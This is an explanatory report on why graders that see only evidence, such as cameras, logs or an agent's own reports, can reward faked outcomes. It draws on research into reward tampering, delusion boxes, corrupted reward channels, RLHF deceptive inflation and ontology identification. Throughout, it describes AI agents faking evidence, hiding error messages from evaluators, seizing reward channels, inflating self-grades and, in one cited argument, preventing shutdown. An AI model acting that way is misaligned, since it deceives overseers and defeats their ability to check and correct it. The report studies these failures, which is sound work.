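# Grading real-world outcomes that an overseer cannot check

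## What does it mean to grade an outcome that cannot be checked?

Engineers produce most of a modern AI system's behaviour by choosing a way to score what the system does, then running an automatic search for behaviour that scores well. Scoring is easy in chess, where a short program can determine the result from the board. It is harder when the goal is a change in the world outside the computer, such as a clean office, a booked flight or diamonds made in a factory. The person or program that decides whether the change took place usually has only evidence to go on, such as a photograph, a measurement, a log file or the AI system's own report. That evidence can be false, and if the score depends on it alone, a false success can earn the same score as a real one.

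The overseer is the person or system responsible for judging whether the AI achieved what its designers wanted. The actor is the AI whose plans or behaviour the overseer judges. A grader is any rule that assigns a score to a plan, an action or an outcome. Companies that test AI agents already use "grader" in roughly this sense. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines it as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, and distinguishes the transcript of a task from its outcome. If an agent says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

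A reward function is a grader that engineers use in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns by trial and error. It gives a number after the AI acts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. "Utility function" is an older term, from economics and decision theory, for a rule that assigns numbers to states of the world according to how desirable they are. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the two by where the score comes from. The agent receives reward as an input, whereas a utility function refers to elements of the agent's own model of the world.

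Engineers can use a grader to train a policy, which is the rule the actor uses to pick its actions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF, a standard recipe for training language models. People judge examples of the model's output, engineers fit a reward model that imitates those judgements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its outputs score highly on the reward model.

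Alternatively, the actor can consult a grader while it is deciding. It considers possible plans, predicts where each would lead, and carries out the one with the highest grade. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that training and planning are both searches, the first through settings of a network's parameters and the second through plans. A wrongly high grade affects training only if the actor happens to try the behaviour that earns it, whereas a planner encounters the mistake as soon as its search reaches a plan that is graded too high, even if nobody has tried that plan before.

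### States, observations and scores

Let s be the complete state of the world at the moment of judgement, and let R(s) be the intended score, which is the score the overseer would give if they knew everything relevant about s. The overseer sees only an observation o = O(s), where the observation function O turns states of the world into pictures, readings or reports. The latent state is the part of s that the observation does not show directly. A grader g assigns a score g(o), and ideally g(O(s)) = R(s) for every state that could occur. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a set-up of this kind to study what happens when people give feedback on a partial view.

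If two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation o but deserve different scores, so that R(s₁) ≠ R(s₂), the grader still gives both the same score, g(o). That score can't equal both R(s₁) and R(s₂), so no function of the observation can score both states correctly.

The proof assumes nothing about g, which could be a lookup table, a large neural network, or a panel of experts with ten years to deliberate. The distances from g(o) to R(s₁) and R(s₂) add up to at least the gap between those two scores, so the grade for at least one of the two states is off by at least half the gap. A grader can be right about every state only if all states that produce the same observation deserve the same score.

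*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, calls the set of worlds that would produce the same observation its "fiber" and proves a parallel result for actions. Adding agents, roles or rounds of reasoning does not help distinguish worlds in the same fiber, but a new observation, such as the result of a tool call, can.

A single camera gives a simple physical case. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) considers an idealised one, without cues from texture, motion or known sizes, for which corridors of different depth produce the same image. A bigger network or more training images would not recover the depth, because the camera lost it before any learning began. The problem turns up in working systems too. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which presents a model that computes rewards for robots from images, lists as a limitation that identical images can get the same reward even when they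 hide a difference relevant to the task. (In that paper's own tests, with two cameras, the whole scene was usually visible, so the limitation did little harm there.)

Real sensors are noisy, and overseers can keep records. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the standard formalism, which accounts for noise by giving each state a probability distribution over observations and lets an agent base its choices on the whole history of observations and actions. A longer record usually leaves fewer possibilities, since a video that starts before the plate was full rules out some that a snapshot cannot. The argument then applies to any histories that still look alike.

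A grader can also do well, in one sense, without telling the states apart. An overseer can assign each state a probability given the observation, B(s | o), and award the average score under that belief, g(o) = Σ B(s | o) R(s). Lang and colleagues model human evaluators this way, but with sequences of states instead of single states. They show that if the human knew the actor's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, the expected score from feedback would equal the true expected score, though they call this case unrealistic.

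*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the related point that there is always a reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to optimising the true objective, but it is often too complicated to use. Neither claim conflicts with the impossibility proof, because a grade can be right on average over a set of look-alike states and still be wrong for every one of them.

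### An apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose job is to put one apricot on a plate. A human observer watches the room through a video camera and presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on the plate. The designers have an environmental goal, which is a goal about the state of the world rather than sensor readings. They want an apricot to be on the plate, but training responds to whether the observer presses the button.

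Suppose the human judges from the camera picture and presses the button, which gives a grade of 1, whenever it shows an apricot on a plate. In the notation, R is 1 if a real apricot is on the plate and 0 otherwise.

| State of the world | Picture | Intended score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real apricot on the plate | Apricot | 1 | 1 |
| Wax apricot on the plate | Apricot | 0 | 1 |
| Empty plate, photograph of an apricot in front of the lens | Apricot | 0 | 1 |
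| Empty plate, old recording playing on the video feed | Apricot | 0 | 1 |
| Empty plate, clear view | Empty plate | 0 | 0 |

If the human never pressed the button for an apricot picture, the three fakes would be graded correctly and the real apricot wrongly. A grade of 0.5 would be off by 0.5 in all four cases. If experience in this kitchen suggests that 98 of every 100 such pictures come from real apricots, a grade of 0.98 is right on average for as long as that proportion holds. But the proportion depends partly on the actor. If the actor starts making wax apricots, the proportion falls while the pictures look the same.

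Arbital lists other ways the AI could get the same reward signal while bypassing the human's judgement. It could take control of the physical button, change how a button press reaches it, or seize the reward channel itself. These are forms of tampering, which means changing the sensors, the feedback or the grader so that the score rises without the intended outcome.

More sensors can expose some fakes, and so can a person who walks in and bites the apricot. Taylor and colleagues describe a similar case with a sandwich, a camera, a scale and a human with a button. A printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale can produce the same readings as a real sandwich, but moving the camera exposes the picture. They then imagine that the AI has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a simulation that responds to every later action just as a room with a sandwich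 would. No further reading through those inputs can distinguish the simulation from a real sandwich. So whether two states look alike depends on which sensors exist, what the overseer does with them, and whether they are still connected to the room.

A grader's accuracy also depends on which states can occur. Arbital describes a toy model in which the variables E₁ to Eₙ represent the environment, and E₁ is 1 when the apricot is there. During training, the designers restrict the AI's actions so that some of the variables stay at zero, and as long as they do, the reward equals E₁ exactly. Later the AI gets a wider range of actions, and some new settings of the variables yield reward with no apricot. The grader made no mistakes in training because the states it would grade wrongly could not occur there, so the training data contained no sign of the problem.

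### Out of sight, too far off, or too hard to judge

An overseer may be unable to check an outcome because it is out of sight, too far in the future, or visible but too hard for the overseer to understand. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a 2026 forum post, objects to treating "hard-to-verify" as a single natural kind, and these three cases do call for different remedies.

The proof covers the case where the outcome is out of the overseer's sight. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback on flat renderings of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the people judging could not tell the difference. Lang and colleagues give a software example in which a user finds no error message in an installation log. The user cannot tell whether the assistant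 skipped the step or tried it, failed, and redirected the error to a place where nobody would read it. Studying the same images or log for longer would not help, but a second camera angle might help in the first case and a direct test of the software might help in the second.

When an outcome lies in the future, the overseer will eventually be able to observe it. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. Until the results arrive, the evidence fits both a good result and a bad one, so the proof still applies. But training needs many grades quickly, and Wei lists verification within seconds among the properties that make a task easy to train on. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports a common argument that judgement about research ideas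 has the same problem, since only time and real-world impact can show whether an idea was good.

Sometimes an overseer can see an outcome but not understand it. R is then a function of the observation o, so a correct grader exists, but the overseer cannot compute it. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. In such cases, evaluators are likely to reward behaviour they believe to be good, possibly at the expense of what is actually good (Lang and Forré, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, 2025).

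Even an overseer who is cleverer than the actor cannot always grade its work correctly. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system could plagiarise a novel and lightly rewrite it, and that this may be much easier than detecting the plagiarism. More time, expert help or a better-informed assistant can still improve grades of this sort, but they cannot extract depth from an image that lacks it.

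The boundaries are blurry. Amodei and colleagues discuss checks that are possible but too time-consuming to repeat, such as having the user spend hours inspecting an office after every cleaning. An overseer who skips such a check knows no more about the outcome than one who cannot make it. Casper and colleagues class partial observability as a tractable problem, which improved methods within RLHF could address, and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental one. Calling partial observability tractable seems fair for a robot hand in a simulator, where the experimenters can add a viewpoint. It is less convincing when the actor can interfere with the new camera too, and Taylor and colleagues doubt that ever more elaborate sensors would keep up with a highly capable system. From here on, this report focuses mainly on outcomes the overseer cannot observe, because even a smarter grader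 would need new information to judge them.

### Outer alignment, inner alignment and robust grading

An actor trained with a good grader may still end up pursuing something other than what the grader rewards. Hubinger and colleagues therefore divide the problem in two. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the objective that designers specify for training and what they intend. Inner alignment means closing the gap between that specified objective and the one the trained model pursues, if it pursues one. In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. After training, the agent may head for red objects that are not doors, even though the reward function correctly rewarded reaching doors.

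Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022) uses "robust grading" to mean capturing what people want in a loss function (a training score in which lower is better) to a very high degree. In practice, the grader must still identify the intended outcome when a capable actor searches hard for high scores. This applies whether the outcome is one apricot or the output of a diamond maximizer, a hypothetical agent that makes as much diamond as it can. The button rule in the apricot kitchen may be accurate for years without being robust in this sense.

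## Why does grading the evidence reward false evidence?

Suppose the actor in the apricot kitchen has two plans. It can fetch an apricot and put it on the plate, which works 90% of the time (otherwise the fruit rolls off). Or it can hold a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera, which produces a convincing picture 99% of the time and never puts fruit on the plate. A grader that gives 1 when the camera image shows an apricot and 0 otherwise gives fetching the apricot an average score of 0.90 and holding up the photograph 0.99, while the intended scores are 0.90 and 0.

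The honest plan gets a lower grade because it must change both the world and the photograph, while the fake only has to change the photograph. If the fake photograph fooled the overseer only 80% of the time, the honest plan would get the better grade. But on harder tasks, even a less convincing fake can win. If honest work succeeds 40% of the time, a fake that convinces the overseer half the time gets a higher grade on average.

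### Search makes rare fakes likely

Plans that fake success may be very rare among those an actor could come up with. Suppose one plan in 10,000 fakes success well enough to outscore every honest plan, and the grader grades the other 9,999 correctly. The actor draws n plans at random and carries out the one with the highest grade. It therefore carries out a fake whenever at least one of the n plans is a fake, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

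| Plans drawn | Chance that the winner is a fake |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

This grader would be 99.99% accurate in a test on random plans. It works well for choosing among ten plans but is useless when there are 100,000 to choose from.

The calculation assumes that draws are independent and that fakes score higher than the best honest plan. An actor that reasons about what raises its grade does not draw at random, so it may find a fake much sooner. But if every workable fake is beyond the actor's abilities, the proportion of fakes is zero and more search does no harm. Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop, because once the actor finds a fake, training makes the same behaviour more frequent.

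Even a simple actor can produce false evidence. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the experiment in which a robot hand blocked the viewer's line of sight. OpenAI and DeepMind were testing a simple form of RLHF in which a person repeatedly picked the better of two short clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

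The simulated hand learned to look as if it were gripping the object when it was not. It needed no plan to mislead anyone, because actors in these experiments began by moving at random. Clips in which the hand happened to line up with the object, and so appeared to grip it, could win comparisons, and training then produced more of them. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. In the notation of states and observations, they changed the observation function O but not the evaluators.

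### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent with complete control over its own inputs. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the best expected result. (No real computer could run it, but it is useful for asking what unlimited search would find.)

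Everything the agent observes passes through a "delusion box". Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a short program d for the box. When the inner environment produces an observation o, the agent receives d(o). At first d leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace d at any time.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to output a reward of 1 forever. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to do this. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Programming the box is worth more than P, and ignoring it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use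 it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau also considered an agent with no reward signal. Its goal is a fixed test inside the agent, and it scores 1 when its observations pass. This agent uses the box too, because the box can supply the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test. Moving the goal inside the agent therefore does not prevent this if the goal still refers to observations. An agent that scores points for predicting its inputs uses the box to make them trivially predictable.

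Only a fourth agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn about the world behind the box from a sequence it wrote itself. This exception is of limited use to someone who wants diamonds. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", not as rigorous theorems throughout.

They then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. With the reward fixed at its maximum, the reinforcement-learning agent can lose reward only if something changes that code. Under their simplified conditions, the optimal agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to survive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to advanced AI. It argues that the optimal policy for a reward maximiser includes stopping people from switching off its computer or ending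 the tampering, and that the AI may behave well beforehand only to avoid suspicion. The argument applies only if the AI actually maximises reward. Training on a reward function may instead produce an AI with a different goal, like the agent that learned to seek red objects.

### A corrupted reward channel

Most errors in a reward signal are milder than a delusion box. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put sensor faults, software bugs, human misjudgements and deliberate hijacking into one model. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s that may alter it on the way to the agent. The agent sees the observed reward

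R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C_s turns every reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works. Averaging many readings reduces ordinary noise, but it doesn't correct this error because the sensor reads 1 every time the robot is in the shower.

They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best agent that knows its environment. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that if any reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

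The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every state's true reward is 1 − R(s) instead of R(s). The mirror world's corruption function reverses the flip, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves identically. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds must add up to 100, so an agent that collects 80 in one collects 20 in the other. This extends the argument about look-alike states to entire worlds. The robot may suspect that the shower reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

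Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem mostly shows that designers need an assumption. The natural one is that some states, such as those where the robot is back in the laboratory, are certainly uncorrupted, and that at most q of the others are corrupt.

That is not enough. Even for environments where the agent can move freely and good states are plentiful, the paper constructs cases in which the long-run regret is 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the agent loses 0.99 of a possible 1 per step. An agent that maximises observed reward fails in this way, and so does one that knows about corruption, treats observed reward only as evidence, and tries to maximise the true reward. The second agent fails because its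 only evidence about the true reward in the shower is the reward it observes there.

Decoupled feedback can avoid this problem by letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The agent can learn the true rewards if it can check every state either from a clean state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of states that give false feedback. In the second case, the majority must be right.

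### Tampering with the function, the feedback or the inputs

Corruption like that in the shower example may happen by accident. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) focuses on tampering by the agent itself and classifies it by what the agent changes. The agent can alter the reward function, either directly or through the feedback that trains it, or it can alter the function's inputs.

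The running example is a gridworld, a small board on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In one version, the designers have mistakenly written an initial reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects this. Two other squares act as switches, one for rocks and one for diamonds, that flip the reward between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them. The agent can tamper with the feedback by avoiding the user, and with the reward function by using the switches. An optimal reinforcement learner sets both rewards to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds.

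In another version, the reward function works as intended, but its input is a view of only four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to this view by visiting a particular square. The fake stays in view as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling all four squares of the view with fakes and walking to the goal area, without touching a real diamond.

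The two kinds of tampering need different remedies. If the agent uses its present reward function to judge the futures it predicts, even those in which the function has changed, it gains nothing directly from flipping the switches, because the present function does not score a future higher for having flipped switches. But if the agent foresees that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it may avoid the user in order to keep collecting rocks. The paper's remedy is to make the agent plan as if no such change were coming. Neither of these measures helps with the taped pictures, because the present function gives those a high score too. For them, the paper bases rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera view.

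When the agent and the grader share a camera, putting a picture over the lens also blocks the agent's own view, so the agent has less incentive to tamper. But an overseer usually watches through a separate camera, which the agent can block without losing its own view.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a badly written reward function. In one boat-racing experiment, the agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. This was gaming, because the score was a poor measure of racing but nothing had interfered with it. Whether a change counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. For example, a robot changes its camera's view whenever it turns its head, which is tampering only if the change goes beyond what the designers meant to allow. A description of the physics alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether an agent has tampered.

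### When does tampering pay?

Later papers give conditions under which tampering beats honest work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an action that rewires the reward to a fixed value higher than any legitimate reward, and proves that taking it beats every course of action without tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a similar result for tampering with a measurement. ("Wireheading" is an older name for seizing one's own reward signal.) The proof assumes that a manipulating action is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions yield an average reward of at most r_task, which is below 1. Manipulating now is then better than working now by at least 1 − r_task, however much the agent cares about the future.

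The proof is only a few lines long because the assumptions already imply most of the result. After an honest step, the agent can do no better than manipulate forever, so by taking that step it has lost one round of full reward. The result would not follow if manipulation carried a penalty or sometimes failed, or if honest work could earn full reward.

Africa and Ting tested a case that fits the assumptions closely. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers, and used the grade as the reward. When Llama summarised news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside grade as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. When Llama graded itself but the grade had no effect on the reward, it still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so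 some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still had an accuracy of 0.75.

Capping the reward from tampering might help if the problem is that this reward is unlimited. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this in a small gridworld where an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agent received a bonus, capped at 0.75 per episode, for relieving artificial "needs" that build up over time. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs at once. On all 200 layouts checked, an agent could earn more than the cap by solving the task, and in the best solutions found, the agent used the reset once or twice and then went on to the goal.

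Agents trained with the reset action rarely learned to do the honest work, even though it was the optimal policy. They solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the action. In a second gridworld, agents solved the task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the action restored performance in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 did not. The agents with the reset action behaved almost randomly, so they had not learned to tamper skilfully. They had failed to learn the task when a little reward was available without doing it. Showing that honest work is the optimal policy therefore does not show that training will find it.

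### When people judge from a partial view

Unlike a fixed test on pixels, people know that an empty log can hide a failure and may mark it down. Lang and colleagues worked out which policies training favours when people give the feedback. They write J for a policy's average true return, and J_obs for the average return it seems to have to a human who sees only the observations and forms a belief about the rest. If observations follow deterministically from states, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

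They define two ways for such a policy to go wrong, compared with the truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the human overestimates the policy's results by more on average, and J_obs is higher. In overjustification, the human underestimates the results by less on average, but J is lower, because the actor has given up real value to make a good impression. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires intent. They prove that when the policy with the highest J_obs is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not have the highest J_obs, the policy with the highest J_obs must show at least one of these faults.

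One of their examples puts numbers on the case of the silent installation log. An assistant has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and the next step is to install a software package called CUDA. The assistant can stop after the drivers, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. Success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5. If the installation fails and the assistant has hidden the error messages, the failure subtracts 5 plus a penalty for hiding them, set here at 1.

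A log that shows only the drivers could result from either a stop or a hidden failure. A stop is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so if the human considers them equally likely, they value the outcome at the average, −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, which the human values correctly. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent value of a failure from −4 to −2. If the installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors appears to be worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5, but is actually worth 3.0. The table compares this with a case in which success is unlikely and the human is very suspicious.

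| Plan after the drivers | Success 50%, suspicion 50%: true value | Apparent value | Success 10%, suspicion 90%: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install, normal log | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training favours hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. It stops doing so once the human's suspicion exceeds five-sixths, but greater suspicion causes a different fault in the second case. When suspicion is nine-tenths, the human gives a lower grade to an assistant that sensibly stops, because its short log looks like a cover-up. Training then favours attempting an installation that will probably fail visibly, which is called overjustification.

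Lang and colleagues checked the example with simulated human choices, and the learned behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. They then gave the learning algorithm the human's exact beliefs, so that it could allow for what the human had not seen. It learned the best policy in three of four test cases, but in the other case the assistant went on hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so the human's choices cannot be used to infer how much each kind of success is worth. The same ambiguity existed in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed the correct result there to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* adds that the size of this ambiguity does not depend on the true values or on the feedback. Designers who know how a human forms beliefs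 could therefore, in principle, work out in advance whether that human's feedback would be enough.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the central point as an inequality. A policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J. A worse policy can score highest only if its error exceeds the best policy's error by at least the true value lost. In the first case in the table, hiding errors loses 0.5 of true value, and its error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the honest installation. In the second, the visible installation loses 3.5 of true value, and its error is 0, compared with −5.4 for stopping.

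A penalty can cancel this advantage. Li and colleagues add a monitor that looks for deception and a verifier that checks the monitor's claims and penalizes the actor when they hold up. With a perfect verifier, and provided some optimal policy is honest, deception is not worthwhile if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds its advantage in evaluation error. For the hidden errors, any expected penalty above 1.5 is enough. The guarantee still holds if the verifier makes small mistakes, as long as a false accusation never scores better than a true one and the penalties stay large enough. But the monitor in this model reads the complete record, including the error message that the human never saw. The theorem therefore helps an overseer who lacks the time to look, but helps much less when the relevant fact was never recorded.

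## Can a goal be written in terms of the world instead of the sensors?

If grading photographs rewards an actor for producing the right photographs, the obvious remedy is to grade the apricot itself. The designers would define the score over the state of the world, s, not the observation. An actor with that goal would gain nothing by covering the camera with a picture of an apricot, even if the picture fooled everyone. But someone still has to write the definition in a form that a computer can apply.

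In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) proposed the test case of specifying a program that would make about as much diamond as any agent physically could, chosen to have as few distractions as possible. Diamond has an unusually sharp definition. Yudkowsky adds up the time that each carbon atom spends covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. Applying this definition requires no judgment about taste or fairness. If it really is sharp, no strange object should satisfy it better than diamond does.

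The program may run on a computer far too large to build, so failure can't be blamed on slow hardware or weak search. But the agent is still part of the world it is changing, so it might damage its own hardware or meet other agents that can predict its choices. A simplified version removes these problems by sealing the computer off from the physical world, apart from its inputs and outputs, and leaving out the other agents. Even this version was unsolved, and Yudkowsky thought the main difficulty left was ontology identification, which means linking a goal stated in human concepts to the AI's own, possibly changing, model of the world.

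### Counting carbon atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* starts from a finite version of AIXI, the idealised agent that Ring and Orseau used. This agent considers every program below a certain length and running time that could be producing its inputs. The best of these programs may contain an atom-by-atom model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding which parts of an arbitrary program represent diamonds. The designers know the meaning only of the program's output, a stream of predicted camera data. They can score predicted pictures of diamonds, but then the goal is again written in terms of the sensors.

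Suppose the designers restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. Each hypothesis must be a simulated universe made of indivisible atoms, as physicists pictured them before discovering the nucleus. The simulation stores each atom as a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A utility function can then count every carbon atom bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Arbital's example also includes a rule for turning simulated light into webcam data, so that the agent can test its hypotheses against what it sees.

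Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes the real world directly. The agent must still explain the results of quantum experiments in terms of classical atoms. Its simplest available explanation is that the universe contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

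A person who cared about diamonds and learned about protons would simply conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons. According to Arbital, this step, called "utility rebinding", has no known formula. Writing the function in terms of today's physics would fix this failure, but physicists have believed in quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental underneath them.

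A goal written in terms of the world may fail long before the AI discovers any new physics. A practical AI would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings, and about atoms only when it was doing chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and a function written for the old data format would then stop working.

Rebinding also involves choices. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. An agent that started with the concept "carbon atom" and later discovered neutrons would have to decide whether its original goal included carbon-14. It could ask its programmers, but if its definition of "programmer" also refers to classical atoms, it would have the same problem identifying them.

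Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this was a problem with the toy example. Diamond is so easy to describe that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it, which everyone agreed was hopeless for real goals. An AI that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer was could presumably use the same method to find programmers under a new theory of physics. Christiano still thought that getting an agent to care about things in the world was a real problem, but he found this a strange way to approach it. His objection seems right about the hand-written function, but whatever the AI learns in its place would then have to pick out the right things in the world.

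### Learning the concept from examples

Engineers would ordinarily teach an AI to recognise success by showing it examples. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski (2018) imagines training a neural network to distinguish recordings of people successfully building a bridge from other recordings, then using it to score an AI agent. The agent can earn a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera.

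The designers can teach the network to recognize a television standing in front of the camera by adding recordings of one and labeling them as failures. But they would have to think of every other trick in advance, and the actor may keep learning new ones after the network has stopped changing. Labels also can't help with a trick that produces exactly the same recording as a real bridge.

Arbital suggests defining diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. This requires a model of the world that represents cause and effect. An arbitrary program may have no such structure, so the agent would have to frame its hypotheses in a causal language, such as a network of variables with arrows between them. But a picture has many causes, including the stone, the light, the lens and the person who put the stone in front of the camera. If some of the training pictures show photographs of diamonds,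 the cause they share with the rest may be only a certain pattern of light.

Christiano pointed out a stranger problem that affects only an AI able to reason about distant civilisations. Such a civilisation could run many simulated copies of the AI, each receiving exactly the same sensory data as the original. The AI could not tell whether it was one of the copies, so the most probable cause of its data would be whatever cause the civilisation had chosen.

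### Scoring the agent's own model

Agents that scored their own observations had an incentive to use Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, responded with an agent that first infers a model of its environment from all its past actions and observations, then computes its score from variables in the model, including ones it never observes. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight. Their owner is content because they believe, from the quiet in the house, that the dogs are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film changes what the owner sees without changing that belief.

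In symbols, let h be the agent's history of actions and observations, q the model it has learned, and z a possible history of the model's hidden states. The score is an average over what may be going on out of sight:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summed over all z.

Hibbard's main example has three hidden switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the value s had at the previous step, and v takes the value r had. Switch s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on, but this result is reversed 1% of the time. The agent has two displays, which show s and v. It scores 1 whenever its guess matches r, which neither display shows. It can also set both displays to values it chooses, which makes them a simple delusion box.

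The agent spends a training period learning the rules of this environment. Its goal then takes effect, which is to match "the environment variable that is not observed". Only r fits that description in the learned model.

As long as the agent watches the displays, it can guess r perfectly, because r is the value that s showed a moment ago. If it starts using the delusion box, its first guess is still certain to be right, the second and third are right 99% of the time, and the fourth is right about 98% of the time. Eventually its guesses are no better than coin tosses. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave the box alone, because it needs accurate beliefs to score well and the box would make them less accurate.

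This is progress, because the agent now has a reason of its own to keep its sensors accurate. But that reason disappears in an environment without randomness, where an agent that knows the rules no longer needs to observe. Hibbard also says that the paper argues from examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. Nothing the agent does can affect the three switches, so the example tests whether it will keep observing them, but not whether it will honestly make something.

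The design depends on the description picking out the right variable. Hibbard notes that it might match no variable or several, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. For a real goal, such as keeping a man called John Smith healthy, the description might include text, photographs and recordings, and Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can match these to the model. But an algorithm that recognises health from photographs of healthy people may pick the variable for looking healthy, which would recreate the bridge classifier's problem inside the model.

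For diamond, the description could refer to structure instead of appearance. Arbital discusses a hypothetical program that searches the AI's world model for things made of six of one component, six of another and six of a third, each linked to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The designers could run the search again whenever the model changed, which would be a form of rebinding. They would need to understand the AI's representation of the world well enough to guess what carbon would look like in it.

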